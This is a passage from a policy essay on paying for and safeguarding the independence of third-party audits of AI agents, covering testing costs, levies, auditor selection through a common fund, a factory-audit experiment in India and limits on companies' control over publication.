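The computing cost of an audit need not be prohibitive. Testing twelve configurations on 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each task, would take 2,400 attempts. At the costs per attempt in the AI research study, that would be about $10,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $216,000 with Claude Opus 4.7. Salaries and a secure test network would add to this, and the auditor would have to repeat much of the work as the parts changed.

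No party has an obvious reason to pay for all of the testing, because most of the benefit goes to the agent's potential victims. Taxpayers could fund it for that reason. Governments could also charge large inference hosts and publishers of model weights a small levy proportional to their revenue, which would exempt volunteers and make the companies that profit from these agents contribute. Donations are easier to arrange but can stop at any time. In OpenClaw's case, some would come from OpenAI, which would raise the same doubt about independence as the Trail of Bits security audit did.

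An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. One remedy is to collect the money in a common fund and let an independent board assign the auditors for a fixed fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned environmental auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is difficult to say how much each contributed. An agent's capabilities are also harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

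Control over publication matters as much as money. OpenAI's right to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is one example. A better contract would let the company correct factual errors and request a short, fixed delay for repairs, but not veto publication. The auditor should also publish the test plan and any financial ties before starting, and keep the logs so that a second auditor can check the result.

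Independent auditing is easier in some ways when an agent's components are open source, because a company cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing access to them. The company can still withdraw free computing credits or future contracts, so an auditor who relies on either should say so in the report.
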